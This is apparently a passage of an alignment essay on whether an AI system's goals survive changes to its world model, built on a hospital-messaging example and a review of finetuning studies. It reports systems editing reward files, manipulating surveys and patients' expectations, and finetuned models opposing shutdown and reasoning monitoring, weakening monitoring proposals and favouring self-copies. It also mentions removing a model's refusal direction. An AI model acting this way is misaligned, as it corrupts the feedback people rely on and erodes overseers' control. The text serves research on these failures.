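In that example, the system's goal was about the patient's state, but it might instead be tied to warm wording, the grader's verdict, or what patients and raters would feel. The same revision affects these goals differently.

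| Goal tied to | Still defined | Ambiguous | Message to a frightened patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm wording | The number of warm phrases in any message | Almost nothing | E ("We're so sorry...") |
| The grader's verdict | The score of any message that a grader scores | Which event counts as the verdict, and what to aim at without a grader | Whatever the grader scores highest, which is E if it counts warm phrases |
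| What patients and raters would feel | Relief in patients who improve in every respect | Mixed cases, and cases where patients and raters differ | D ("Your surgeon has done this operation 900 times"), if patients' feelings decide |

If the goal is tied to wording, the system can count phrases as easily as before. Even if its new model accurately predicts that "whatever happens" will alarm a patient, the system will still send message E. The goal would become ambiguous only if the system changed how it categorizes language, for example by starting to distinguish sincere apologies from formulaic ones.

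A goal defined by the grader's verdict can become ambiguous when the world model changes, even though a score is only a number. The old model may have represented the verdict as a single event, in which the grader approves of a message. In a more detailed model, a network computes a score, a program writes it to a file, and a training process reads the file. A system that could edit the file could make the training process read a score that the network never computed. De Blanc rejected goals defined by inputs such as a reward signal, because the signal is only a proxy for what the agent's builders want and because the agent may try to manipulate whatever produces it.

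If the goal is tied to what people would feel, the revision splits relief itself into hormones, expectations and behaviour. Message D may improve all three in a frightened patient, so the system can send it without deciding which one matters. With a resigned patient, the system has to decide. He is already comforted and needs no message if relief means low stress hormones, but he may need message D more than anyone else on the ward if it means expecting things to go well.

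The new model may also separate people whom the old one grouped together. If the old goal was that "people feel comforted", the system didn't have to distinguish a patient from a rater imagining surgery. Once the system distinguishes them, it has to choose between the rater's liking for E and the patient's alarm at it. The goal still determines what kind of evidence would help, which is more evidence about how people respond.

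### Concepts that splinter

Such cases are examples of what Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, calls *model splintering*. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, describe it as a change in conditions so large that previously valid concepts and definitions no longer hold. "Honour" may be a human example. It once covered a person's reputation, honesty and family standing, and someone brought up to value honour now has to decide which of these to care about.

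Armstrong thinks small and large changes belong in one framework. In *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, he said that a car in a slightly different colour is obviously still a car, but that after an extreme change of ontology it may be really unclear what to do. The resigned patient is somewhere in between, since the old concept of comfort gives some guidance about him but doesn't settle his case.

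Spizzirri argues that developers can in principle detect an ordinary distribution shift and correct it by retraining on new data. When a concept splits, however, the new data don't show which part of it the system should keep, so someone has to decide what the raters should be rating. His examples include fairness in markets where AI systems trade, and helpfulness in a world full of AI-generated misinformation, which he considers a different concept from helpfulness in a world without it. The helpfulness example is doubtful, because being helpful may still mean giving people what they need, which now includes more help judging sources. If the concept has stayed the same, new ratings can bring the system up to date.

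### Which values survive better theories

Ngo's essay *Science-informed normativity* (2022) asks more generally whether people's values converge or diverge as they improve their picture of the world and restate those values in its terms.

One of Ngo's examples compares an egoist, who cares only about her own pleasure, with a utilitarian, who cares about everyone's. Their values move closer when both accept Derek Parfit's argument that being the same person over time is a matter of degree. The utilitarian's values hardly change, but the egoist no longer has a single "future self" to care about. If she is reasonable, she will start to give some weight to people who are partly her.

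In another example, two people start with almost the same values, but their values come to differ. Both make sacrifices to avoid coercing anyone. They then come to see their own minds as made of parts that want different things, such as a career, relationships and a clear conscience. One decides that her rule against coercion still covers only other people. The other decides that using guilt to force herself to do things is also coercion, and does it less.

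Two copies of the hospital system could diverge in the same way. Their goals might match on every patient in the old model, but after the revision one copy could count resigned patients as comforted while the other didn't. The ratings collected before the revision would fit both goals.

Ngo's question depends on what counts as a reasonable restatement. Without some limit, a person could pretend that the old picture was still true and keep acting on it. It seems irrational to call souls a meaningless concept and still claim to value people's souls. Ngo suggests that our standards of rationality will also change as we learn more, and is more optimistic that people will converge on those standards than on moral values. De Blanc's mapping can be seen as one precise proposal for a reasonable restatement. The polite patient example shows how a restatement can preserve everything the old model predicted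 and still lose the goal's purpose.

### Whether people find this easy

Quantum mechanics is an easy test of whether goals survive a change in world model, because people and dogs are still there to care about after you learn it. Some people think the problem is exaggerated because physics students still care about their friends and object to cruelty after learning quantum mechanics, but this is weak evidence about harder cases.

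A change of religion, or of views on personal identity or consciousness, is more likely to affect what someone values. A man who looks after the family grave to please his ancestors might stop if he concludes that they no longer exist, or he might carry on out of respect for their memory. Both reactions are common, so we couldn't predict his from the goal alone.

A defender could reply that the man's real value was respect or family loyalty all along, and that this survived. That reply makes the claim true by definition, because any value that disappears is then counted as never having been real. The claim then can't help a developer predict which of a system's present goals will survive a revision.

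History is also weaker evidence than it seems. Many societies stopped explaining disease by curses and went on valuing health and kindness, but some of this happened because people who believed in curses died and their grandchildren used the same words with a different picture of the world. A society can keep its vocabulary this way without any one person translating a goal from the old picture to the new one.

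The best explanation for why people's values are as stable as they are may not apply to machines. Ngo suggests that evolved instincts and emotions strongly shape our values, and that these work with a more primitive picture of the world than the rest of the brain does. Our horror at cruelty would then survive a physics course because learning physics doesn't change the part of the brain that produces the horror. A language model may have no separate part like this, so new training could change both how it represents patients and how it reacts to them. A frozen reward model is separate, but it contains only old predictions of people's responses.

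### Why goals tied to responses are exposed too

A goal tied to human responses is vulnerable to changes in how the system represents people. One change on Ngo's list is becoming an illusionist about consciousness, someone who holds that conscious experience, as we ordinarily think of it, is an illusion. A system whose goal was defined by what patients consciously feel might conclude that nothing satisfies the definition, just as the believer who lost his faith concluded that nothing was sinful. It might instead decide that "feeling" had always referred to whatever makes patients tremble and ask for sedatives. Its old goal wouldn't determine which conclusion to draw.

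An AI system's actions can also change the people whose responses define its goal, by influencing the preferences they will later judge it by. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) calls this *performative target shift*. For instance, people who deal with AI systems every day may gradually become more willing to let them act on their own.

In the hospital, patients who receive warm messages for years might start to treat a plain message as a sign of bad news. Warm wording would then comfort them because the system had taught them to expect it. This could happen by accident, but a system that plans ahead could do it on purpose if changing patients' expectations were easier than calming their fears. A system that only counts warm phrases has no such motive, since its score doesn't depend on patients. Tying the goal to people's current responses would remove the motive, but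 the system would then keep writing for today's patients even after patients had changed for reasons unrelated to the system.

### Learning where the responses came from

A better world model also includes a better explanation of why people respond as they do. *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) examines how this could change an AI system's values. It begins with someone who believes that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discovers that a pill gave her this belief. The belief could still be true, but she no longer has a good reason to hold it. An *evolutionary debunking argument* applies the same reasoning to values. Natural selection shaped our values by favouring what helped our ancestors reproduce, whether or not it was morally right, so according to the argument we have no good reason to trust them.

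These arguments are very controversial, and some philosophers reject them because they seem to undermine too many of our other beliefs. But an AI system might accept such an argument even if it is a bad one, and apply it to its own values. It would know that people had shaped those values, and that people often influence others in ways that have little to do with truth. Dale and Saad compare this with children who reject what they were taught once they decide that their parents put undue pressure on them.

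Response-dependence protects some concepts from debunking. As Dale and Saad note, nobody can debunk the rules of etiquette by explaining where they came from, because people's attitudes are what make them the rules. The concept "comforting" is similar. If evolution made a sympathetic voice calming, learning this doesn't stop the voice from calming a patient.

The protection is weaker when an account relies on the responses people *would* have if they knew more. Dale and Saad consider a view on which moral facts are whatever people would accept after reflecting with full information. Suppose someone believes that wasting food is always wrong, and that people who knew how this belief evolved would give it up. On this view, evidence about how the belief evolved is evidence that it is false.

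Developers who want to anchor "cruel" in human responses have to choose which responses to use. The responses raters actually give include the raters' mistakes. If developers instead use the responses that better-informed raters would give, what counts as cruel depends on facts about human psychology and its history, so the system's views about cruelty will still change with its world model.

Hiding the arguments from a system probably wouldn't work. Dale and Saad expect capable systems to find or reconstruct them, and a system might take their absence as a sign that they were good. If it first encountered them after release, its values could change when developers were no longer training it. Dale and Saad think it is safer for a system to change its values too little in response to such arguments than too much. Responding badly could make a safe system dangerous, and responding well wouldn't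 fix a system that was already dangerous.

Dale and Saad's own proposal is a "parliament" of AI systems with different outlooks, such as a utilitarian, a deontologist and a defender of common-sense morality. The parliament could act only if most or all of its members agreed. If an argument persuaded only one member, the parliament would usually do nothing, which people could correct later. They acknowledge that this doesn't help when inaction is itself dangerous, such as on a motorway.

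### Asking people again

After a revision, developers can collect new ratings. If the system's goal is about patients' responses, it has a reason to use the information in the new ratings. If the goal is the grader's approval, the ratings change the grader and the system adapts to the changed grader. If the goal is warm wording, telling the system what patients said won't be enough, and the new ratings will help only if further training changes the goal.

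The questions must also be ones people can answer. Patients can't say whether a certain level of stress hormones with a certain expectation of complications counts as comfort, but after their operations they can say whether they would want someone to leave them in the state they were in the night before. Resigned patients might clearly say no, which would mean that people had an opinion all along and the developers just hadn't asked for it.

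In other cases, people may have no existing opinion to discover. Suppose the system can also recommend sedation, and the developers ask whether a patient who feels nothing is comforted. Some people will say yes and others no, and many will never have thought about it, so the wording of the question could decide the result. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* describes a proposal by Gabriel and Keeling (2025) for a related problem, disagreement about values. They would align AI with principles that come from a fair process rather than with a fixed set of values. A hospital could repeat such a process after each revision, but people would be making a new decision about comfort, and earlier ratings couldn't show whether it was correct.

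The system may have its own interest in the answers. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, points out that an agent that will learn new values later still acts on its current ones until then, so it has a motive to manipulate what it learns. If the hospital system currently counts resigned patients as half comforted, it would do better by that standard if patients said the same next week, and it could word the survey so that they did. Armstrong presents an "indifferent" agent that has no such motive, but it remains an open question whether ordinary training on ratings would produce one.

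### Staying uncertain

The system could also keep several candidate goals after the revision and try to do reasonably well on all of them. Suppose it isn't sure whether comfort is a low level of stress hormones or a hopeful expectation, and gives the two equal weight. It has two new messages, with scores invented for this example.

| Message | Stress hormones | Expectation | Average | Lower score |
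|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.65 | 0.3 |
| G | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.6 |

A system that maximises the average sends F, as it would if it were certain that only hormones mattered. A system that maximises the lower score sends G. So uncertainty makes a system cautious only if the system also has a cautious rule for acting on it. Both rules need a common scale for hormones and expectations, and the old ratings don't provide one.

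Uncertainty also helps only if the right goal is among the candidates. A system that is unsure whether to aim at warm wording or at raters' approval will never consider a patient's relief. Dale and Saad add that debunking arguments cause a similar problem for systems that are uncertain about people's values and learn them by cooperating with people. Such a system could treat a debunking argument as a reason to doubt everything people tell it about their values.

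An uncertain system can ask people for help, but they have limited time to answer. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024) tests this approach in CoinRun, the game in which an agent learned to run right instead of collecting the coin. The agent can ask a supervisor for help in unfamiliar levels. The researchers don't include a penalty for asking in its reward, because the appropriate penalty varies so much between applications. Instead, they measure how well the agent performs at a given frequency of requests. Developers of a hospital system would need a similar measurement to decide how many questions per day to accept in exchange for greater safety.

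### Extending a concept from labelled cases

Armstrong's own solution is *concept extrapolation*, which means taking a concept that a system learned in training and extending it safely to new conditions. The system first generates several concepts that all fit the labelled cases, then finds new cases on which they disagree. A person can look at those cases and choose between the concepts.

Armstrong and colleagues tested this in CoinRun. They trained a standard agent on 100,000 levels with the coin always at the right-hand end, then tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places. They compared it with a simple policy that switched at random between three ways of moving right.

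Their own agent first trained on the same kind of levels. It then explored 50 of the new levels without reward, and an algorithm compared what it saw there with what had and hadn't earned reward before. The algorithm produced two candidate reward functions, one for getting the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end. One version of the agent maximised the average of the two. For another version, a person could pick the right candidate by looking at a picture of success under each. This version then trained for another 100,000 steps in the new levels with the chosen reward function.

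| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Random moves to the right | 55.50% |
| Standard agent | 59.13% |
| Average of the two candidates | 65.42% |
| Candidate that a person picked | 71.70% |

The standard agent beat the random policy by less than four points, probably because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava. After a single choice by a person, the final agent beat the random policy by about 16 points. Some of that gain may come from practice in the new levels, which the standard agent didn't get. But practice alone wouldn't explain why the final agent went back for a coin it had passed, in a level where the standard agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall. The final agent still missed the coin in more than a quarter of the levels. The algorithm is proprietary, and its developers ran the test.

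A simpler method, varying the coin's position during training, also works in this game. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that when the position varied within the rightmost 20% of the level, the agent learned to find the coin anywhere. This method requires developers to know in advance which two things to separate, and concept extrapolation is meant for cases where they don't.

CoinRun tests only part of what an agent would have to do if its world model were revised. The coin and the wall appeared in the images throughout, and only their arrangement changed, so the agent never had to restate its goal in new categories. Choosing between the candidate goals was also easy, because people can readily tell a picture of a coin from a picture of a wall. In the hospital example, one candidate might be that patients feel relief and the other that they politely pretend to. Pictures of either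 goal being met could show the same smiling patient, so the person choosing would need to ask her how she felt.

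## Experiments that change a model's beliefs and measure its preferences

The CoinRun experiments moved the coin but did not change the agent's categories. To show how revising a trained system's world model affects its goal, an experiment would have to meet three requirements.

- **It changes categories.** Teaching the hospital system that apologies alarm patients adds a fact. Teaching it that "fear" was always a mixture of three unrelated states changes a category.
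- **It keeps values out of the training data.** If the documents about the three states also mention which one matters, the system can simply copy that.
- **It measures preferences before and after.** The choices should include some, like the one between messages D and E, where wording, approval and comfort give different answers.

None of the studies below meets all three. The closest ones change what a model says about minds, usually its own.

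### Whether an implanted belief takes hold

The model also has to believe what it has learned, not just repeat it. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Believe It or Not* with synthetic document finetuning, the method used in the o3 experiments. They taught 24 false facts to Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time, then checked whether it used each fact in related tasks, kept to it when challenged, and represented it internally as true.

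The method worked well for plausible false facts, such as the claim that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. Another model with this belief, Qwen3-32B, acknowledged in its reasoning that 350°F was the common advice but still settled on 450°F. A persuasive prompt also made models use false facts, but the models often abandoned those facts when challenged.

False beliefs that contradict basic science were less secure. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law in physics problems, and the belief also affected its estimates of how likely astronomers are to find exoplanets. But when the researchers showed it a text stating the law and asked what was false, it could identify the law as the error.

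Slocum and colleagues' result matters for experiments that measure preferences, though they didn't measure preferences themselves. If a model is trained on a strange new physics and still calls the same acts cruel, its concept of cruelty may have survived a change in its beliefs, or the model may never have accepted the physics.

Researchers have mostly used the method for other kinds of belief. *Social Priors* (2026) lists beliefs about the world, about the model's own training and graders, and about how AI systems behave, and it adds beliefs about users. A model can adopt all of these beliefs without learning new categories.

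### Training a model to say it is conscious

In *Consciousness Cluster*, Chua, Betley and colleagues (2026) finetuned GPT-4.1, which normally denies being conscious, on 600 short questions and answers. In these, the model claims to be conscious and to have feelings, while still calling itself an AI. They then tested 20 preferences that the training data didn't mention.

The largest shifts concerned self-preservation, autonomy and privacy of thought. Unlike the original, the finetuned model sometimes expressed sadness about being shut down. It also expressed opposition to people monitoring its reasoning, a desire for memory that lasts between conversations, and the view that it deserved moral consideration. But its responses about red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, and about wanting a physical body didn't clearly change.

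Some of the model's actions changed too. When a simulated colleague asked it to contribute to a proposal for monitoring AI reasoning, it sometimes added clauses to limit the monitoring. It acted on its new preferences only when the researchers prompted it to, and they didn't see it sabotage any task.

A comparison model trained to say that it was running on a toaster didn't differ significantly from the original GPT-4.1, so an odd self-description isn't enough to produce these preferences. When trained to claim consciousness, the open models Qwen3-30B and DeepSeek-V3.1 shifted in the same directions as GPT-4.1, but less strongly. Claude Opus 4.0 and 4.1, which express uncertainty about whether they are conscious, had several similar preferences without any finetuning.

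The study measures preferences before and after training and keeps them out of the training data. The researchers point out that a training answer such as "I feel angry when I am shut down" would have defeated the purpose. In *When AI Says It Feels*, by contrast, Ishikawa, Ikeda and Ohba (2026) rewarded models for human-like answers to questions such as whether they want to continue existing, so we would learn little from those models expressing a wish to survive.

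But a model doesn't need new categories to claim consciousness. GPT-4.1 reclassifies itself from "not conscious" to "conscious" and leaves both categories unchanged, much as a child who learns that whales are mammals stops counting them as fish.

### Where the new preferences came from

Chua and colleagues consider two explanations. The first is that the model might have become more like a human, since humans are conscious and value survival and privacy. However, the finetuned model always described itself as an AI, and a model trained to claim to be a conscious human behaved somewhat differently. The second is that the model learned to play a conscious AI, a character familiar from human writing. In support of this, prompting the original GPT-4.1 to act as if it were conscious generally shifted its preferences in the same directions, and much more strongly than finetuning did.

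A commenter on the researchers' post suggested that GPT-4.1's values had hardly changed. The commenter asked the original model to imagine a new type of AI that was certainly conscious, and to rate ways of treating it from −5 to 5. The model gave 5 to moral consideration, 4 to greater autonomy, and −4 to permanently deleting the AI's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. These ratings correlated strongly with the study's results (r = 0.77). The model gave red-teaming 0, which fits the lack of a clear change on that topic in the study, but it gave a physical body 2, which fits less well.

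This was one answer to one prompt, but it suggests a simple explanation. If a nurse learns that a patient she thought was unconscious has been awake all along, she will start telling him what she is doing. Her values haven't changed, but she now knows that they apply to him. GPT-4.1 may likewise have already had views about how to treat conscious AI systems, then started to count itself as one.

It is also unclear whether the finetuning changed what the model believes or only how it talks. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) studied denials of consciousness in OLMo, an open model. When the prompt said that the model had no inner life, its finetuned versions denied being conscious in 92% to 96% of cases. Without the formatting that marks a text as a chat, this fell to between 49% and 53%, about the same as the base model. Much of the denial was therefore a habit tied to the chat format, and a claim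 of consciousness could be too.

Looking inside the network may help. *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Small Large Language Models* (Kaiser and Enderby, 2026) checked models' answers about their own consciousness with classifiers trained on internal activity. *LLMs Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt, 2025) prompted a Llama model to attend to its own processing. Suppressing features related to deception and role-play made the model report experiences more often. If those reports were just role-play, they should have become rarer. But this result concerns claims of experience, not the preferences that came with them in GPT-4.1.

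### Training that implies a character

Narrow training can change a model's values without changing any belief about minds. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026), Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat finetuned GPT-4.1 on 200 economics answers written in dry academic prose without mentioning parties or politicians. Right-leaning answers moved the model to the right on subjects such as criminal justice, and left-leaning answers moved it to the left.

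The effect also appeared with human-written text. After training on 147 questions and answers from right-leaning think tanks, mostly about tax and economic policy, the model's average score on environmental questions fell from 0.63 to 0.49 on a scale from 0 (right) to 1 (left). A model trained on 100 answers expressing right-coded musical tastes, such as a preference for country music, scored 0.65 out of 1 on a test of extreme right-wing views, compared with 0.09 for the original model.

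The slant of the data does not account for all of this, since the model trained on right-leaning economics and the one trained on deliberately balanced economics both scored 0.28 on the same test.

Graham and colleagues think a model infers an identity from its training data and applies it elsewhere. They cite Betley and others (2025), where training on outdated bird taxonomy shifted a model's apparent identity. This is a problem for experiments meant to change a model's categories, because old bird names also suggest an author from an earlier era. If such a model then approved of caning schoolboys, it could be imitating that author rather than applying its new bird categories. A good experiment would need a comparison model trained on text that suggests the same author but leaves the categories alone.

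### Changing what "I" refers to

*The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models* (Hao and Ho, 2026) comes closest to testing a change in categories. A language model could use "I" to mean its weights, the process now running, its model family, its goal or its preferences. Hao and Ho trained five open models on each of these meanings in turn, using 1,200 short dialogues per version. The dialogues explained what the model is and when it would end. Another AI model checked that they contained no preferences, intentions or value judgments.

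The researchers then asked the model whether to approve a plan that would end one of the five things and keep the rest. In a second scenario, the plan would shut down the current system, delete its weights and give its work to either an identical copy or an unrelated model.

| What the model learned to call "I" | Change in how often it refused to let that thing end | Approved an identical replacement | Approved an unrelated replacement |
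|---|---|---|---|
| Its weights | +45 points | 74% | 18% |
| The running process | +52 points | 11% | 5% |
| Its model family | +27 points | 74% | 28% |
| Its goal | +8 points | 95% | 52% |
| Its preferences | +24 points | 84% | 13% |
| No such training | – | 47% | 58% |

Each version became more protective of the thing it had learned to call "I", and usually less protective of the others. The version that identified with its weights approved the deletion of its own copy in 74% of cases when an identical one existed elsewhere. Its choices followed the definition it had learned, under which it survives as long as the same weights exist somewhere. If the 1,200 dialogues about weights had simply made weights seem important, it should have resisted the deletion.

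The training also increased support for self-copying. The original models approved a pointless extra copy of themselves in 15% of cases, while the four trained versions whose "I" could exist in several places approved one in 42% to 53%.

Hao and Ho kept explicit values out of the data, but the ordinary words in it still carried associations. For example, the sentence "You end when that tensor no longer exists" states no preference, but people in human writing usually don't want to end. The models chose between options in imagined scenarios, so we don't know how they would act in real ones. The researchers also trained each version only once.

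These preferences also seem less firmly anchored than a person's, because the models' choices changed with the definition of "I" they had just learned. A person's fear of death doesn't depend on such a definition. If someone told a nurse 1,200 times that she is her job and ends only when the hospital abolishes the post, she still wouldn't agree to die so that an identical nurse could take over.

### Which things have minds

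Some of the hospital system's concern for patients might rest on its belief that patients have minds. *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs* (Kim, Street and colleagues, 2026) examines how a model's claims about its own mind relate to its views about other minds. The study used three small models (Llama-3-8B and two versions of Gemma 2) that had already been through the usual finetuning.

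Kim and colleagues changed the models' internal activity directly. Earlier research had found a direction in that activity that separates harmful from harmless requests, and removing it makes models stop refusing. They treat removing this direction as a way to undo the effects of safety finetuning. They also calculated a "consciousness vector", the average difference in activity between text that affirms and text that denies a model's consciousness, and added it to the model's activity while the model answered.

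The models rated, on a scale from 0 to 10, how much various things have minds, intentions, emotions and the like. The human averages came from a survey of 500 Americans.

| Thing rated | Finetuned model | Refusal direction removed | Consciousness vector added | People's ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 2.17 | 4.77 | 7.04 | – |
| Chatbots | 2.41 | 4.39 | 6.95 | 2.57 |
| Cars, televisions and other technology | 1.88 | 3.66 | 6.82 | 1.86 |
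| Mountains, the ocean and other natural things | 2.26 | 4.33 | 6.99 | 2.36 |
| Animals | 4.04 | 5.59 | 7.54 | 6.25 |
| Humans | 7.00 | 7.57 | 7.11 | – |

The finetuned models rated animals well below the human average, and both interventions raised that rating. Ratings of humans didn't change significantly, and neither did scores on tests of reasoning about other people's thoughts. Kim and colleagues conclude that teaching models to deny having minds also makes them attribute less mind to animals and objects.

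This only partly restored human beliefs. The models already agreed with people about cars, mountains and chatbots before any intervention, but with the consciousness vector they rated a car's mind almost as highly as a human's.

The models' answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, moved closer to human answers. On a scale from −1 to 1, their average answer on whether there is life after death rose from −0.73 to −0.07 without the refusal direction and to 0.53 with the vector, against a human average of 0.61. Their average answer on having a sense of control over one's life rose from 0.10 to 0.18 without the refusal direction and to 0.46 with the vector, against a human average of 0.54. Over 95 questions, the KL divergence between human and model answers fell by 0.31 without the refusal direction and by 0.83 with the vector. The vector had its largest effect on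 questions about values, where the divergence fell by 1.42.

The vector may also make models more agreeable in general, since they rated everything near 7 when it was applied. As a check, Kim and colleagues compared directions inside the network using questions about physical properties, such as a robot's durability, but this didn't test whether the vector also makes a model agree with those questions. Geoff Keeling, one of the researchers, told Live Science that "it's kind of unsurprising" that a model gives human-like answers when you push it so hard toward a human's way of thinking.

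It is also unclear whether a model's view of its own consciousness drives the other changes. Kim and colleagues say this remains untested, but their results for the larger Gemma model count against it. Removing the refusal direction raised that model's rating of animals from 2.92 to 4.12, but raised its rating of its own consciousness only from 0.00 to 0.15.

These are survey answers, but Kim and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Caviola and others in which people and language models chose whether to give medicine to a sick human or a sick chimpanzee. The experimenters varied how mentally capable each was. The models responded to these differences more strongly than people did, and favoured the chimpanzee when it had the more capable mind.

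### What a fixed cue or response would predict

After finetuning, some of the models' preferences, including GPT-4.1's attitude to shutdown, changed in line with what the models had learned to say about minds and selves. If that attitude depended only on the wording of the question, GPT-4.1 would have given the same answers as before. The answers would also have stayed the same if its goal were tied to the approval that raters had given earlier, because nobody collected new ratings on shutdown.

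More flexible versions of both positions can explain this. People would probably object more to deleting an AI system if they became convinced it was conscious, so a goal based on how people *would* respond should shift in the same way. A learned feature for "conscious being" could also produce the shift, if human writing connects being conscious with wanting to live.

These explanations are hard to separate because people have written so much about conscious machines. A better test would use a kind of mind that nobody has written about, so the model would have no existing character to imitate. Researchers could explain the case to people and to the model, then compare their preferences.

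### Changes in physical categories

None of these experiments replaced a model's basic physical categories, as happens in de Blanc's example of an agent that switches from classical to quantum physics. The inverse cube law, for instance, still relates the same masses and distances. A target behaviour in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026), in which the model acts as if it lives in the 19th century, might come closer. The test questions include what year it is and how to tell if a storm is coming. Researchers could add questions about cruelty, but the answers might reflect Victorian manners more than the physics of the period.

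Because implausible beliefs take hold only weakly, researchers could start with a model that has never learned modern physics. They could train it only on text from before 1900, give it a goal through ratings, and then teach it quantum mechanics from textbooks that don't discuss values. They could train a second copy on the same amount of new geology instead, to measure how much further training alone changes its choices.

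Even then, a model that kept its goal might have passed an easy test, as the physics student did when she saw the boys throwing stones at the dog. Changing psychological categories would be a harder test for the hospital system. It would also be easier to carry out, because a new theory of fear is more believable than a new law of gravity. The documents could describe fear as three separate states without saying which one matters. Messages that improve one state and worsen another would then be the informative cases.
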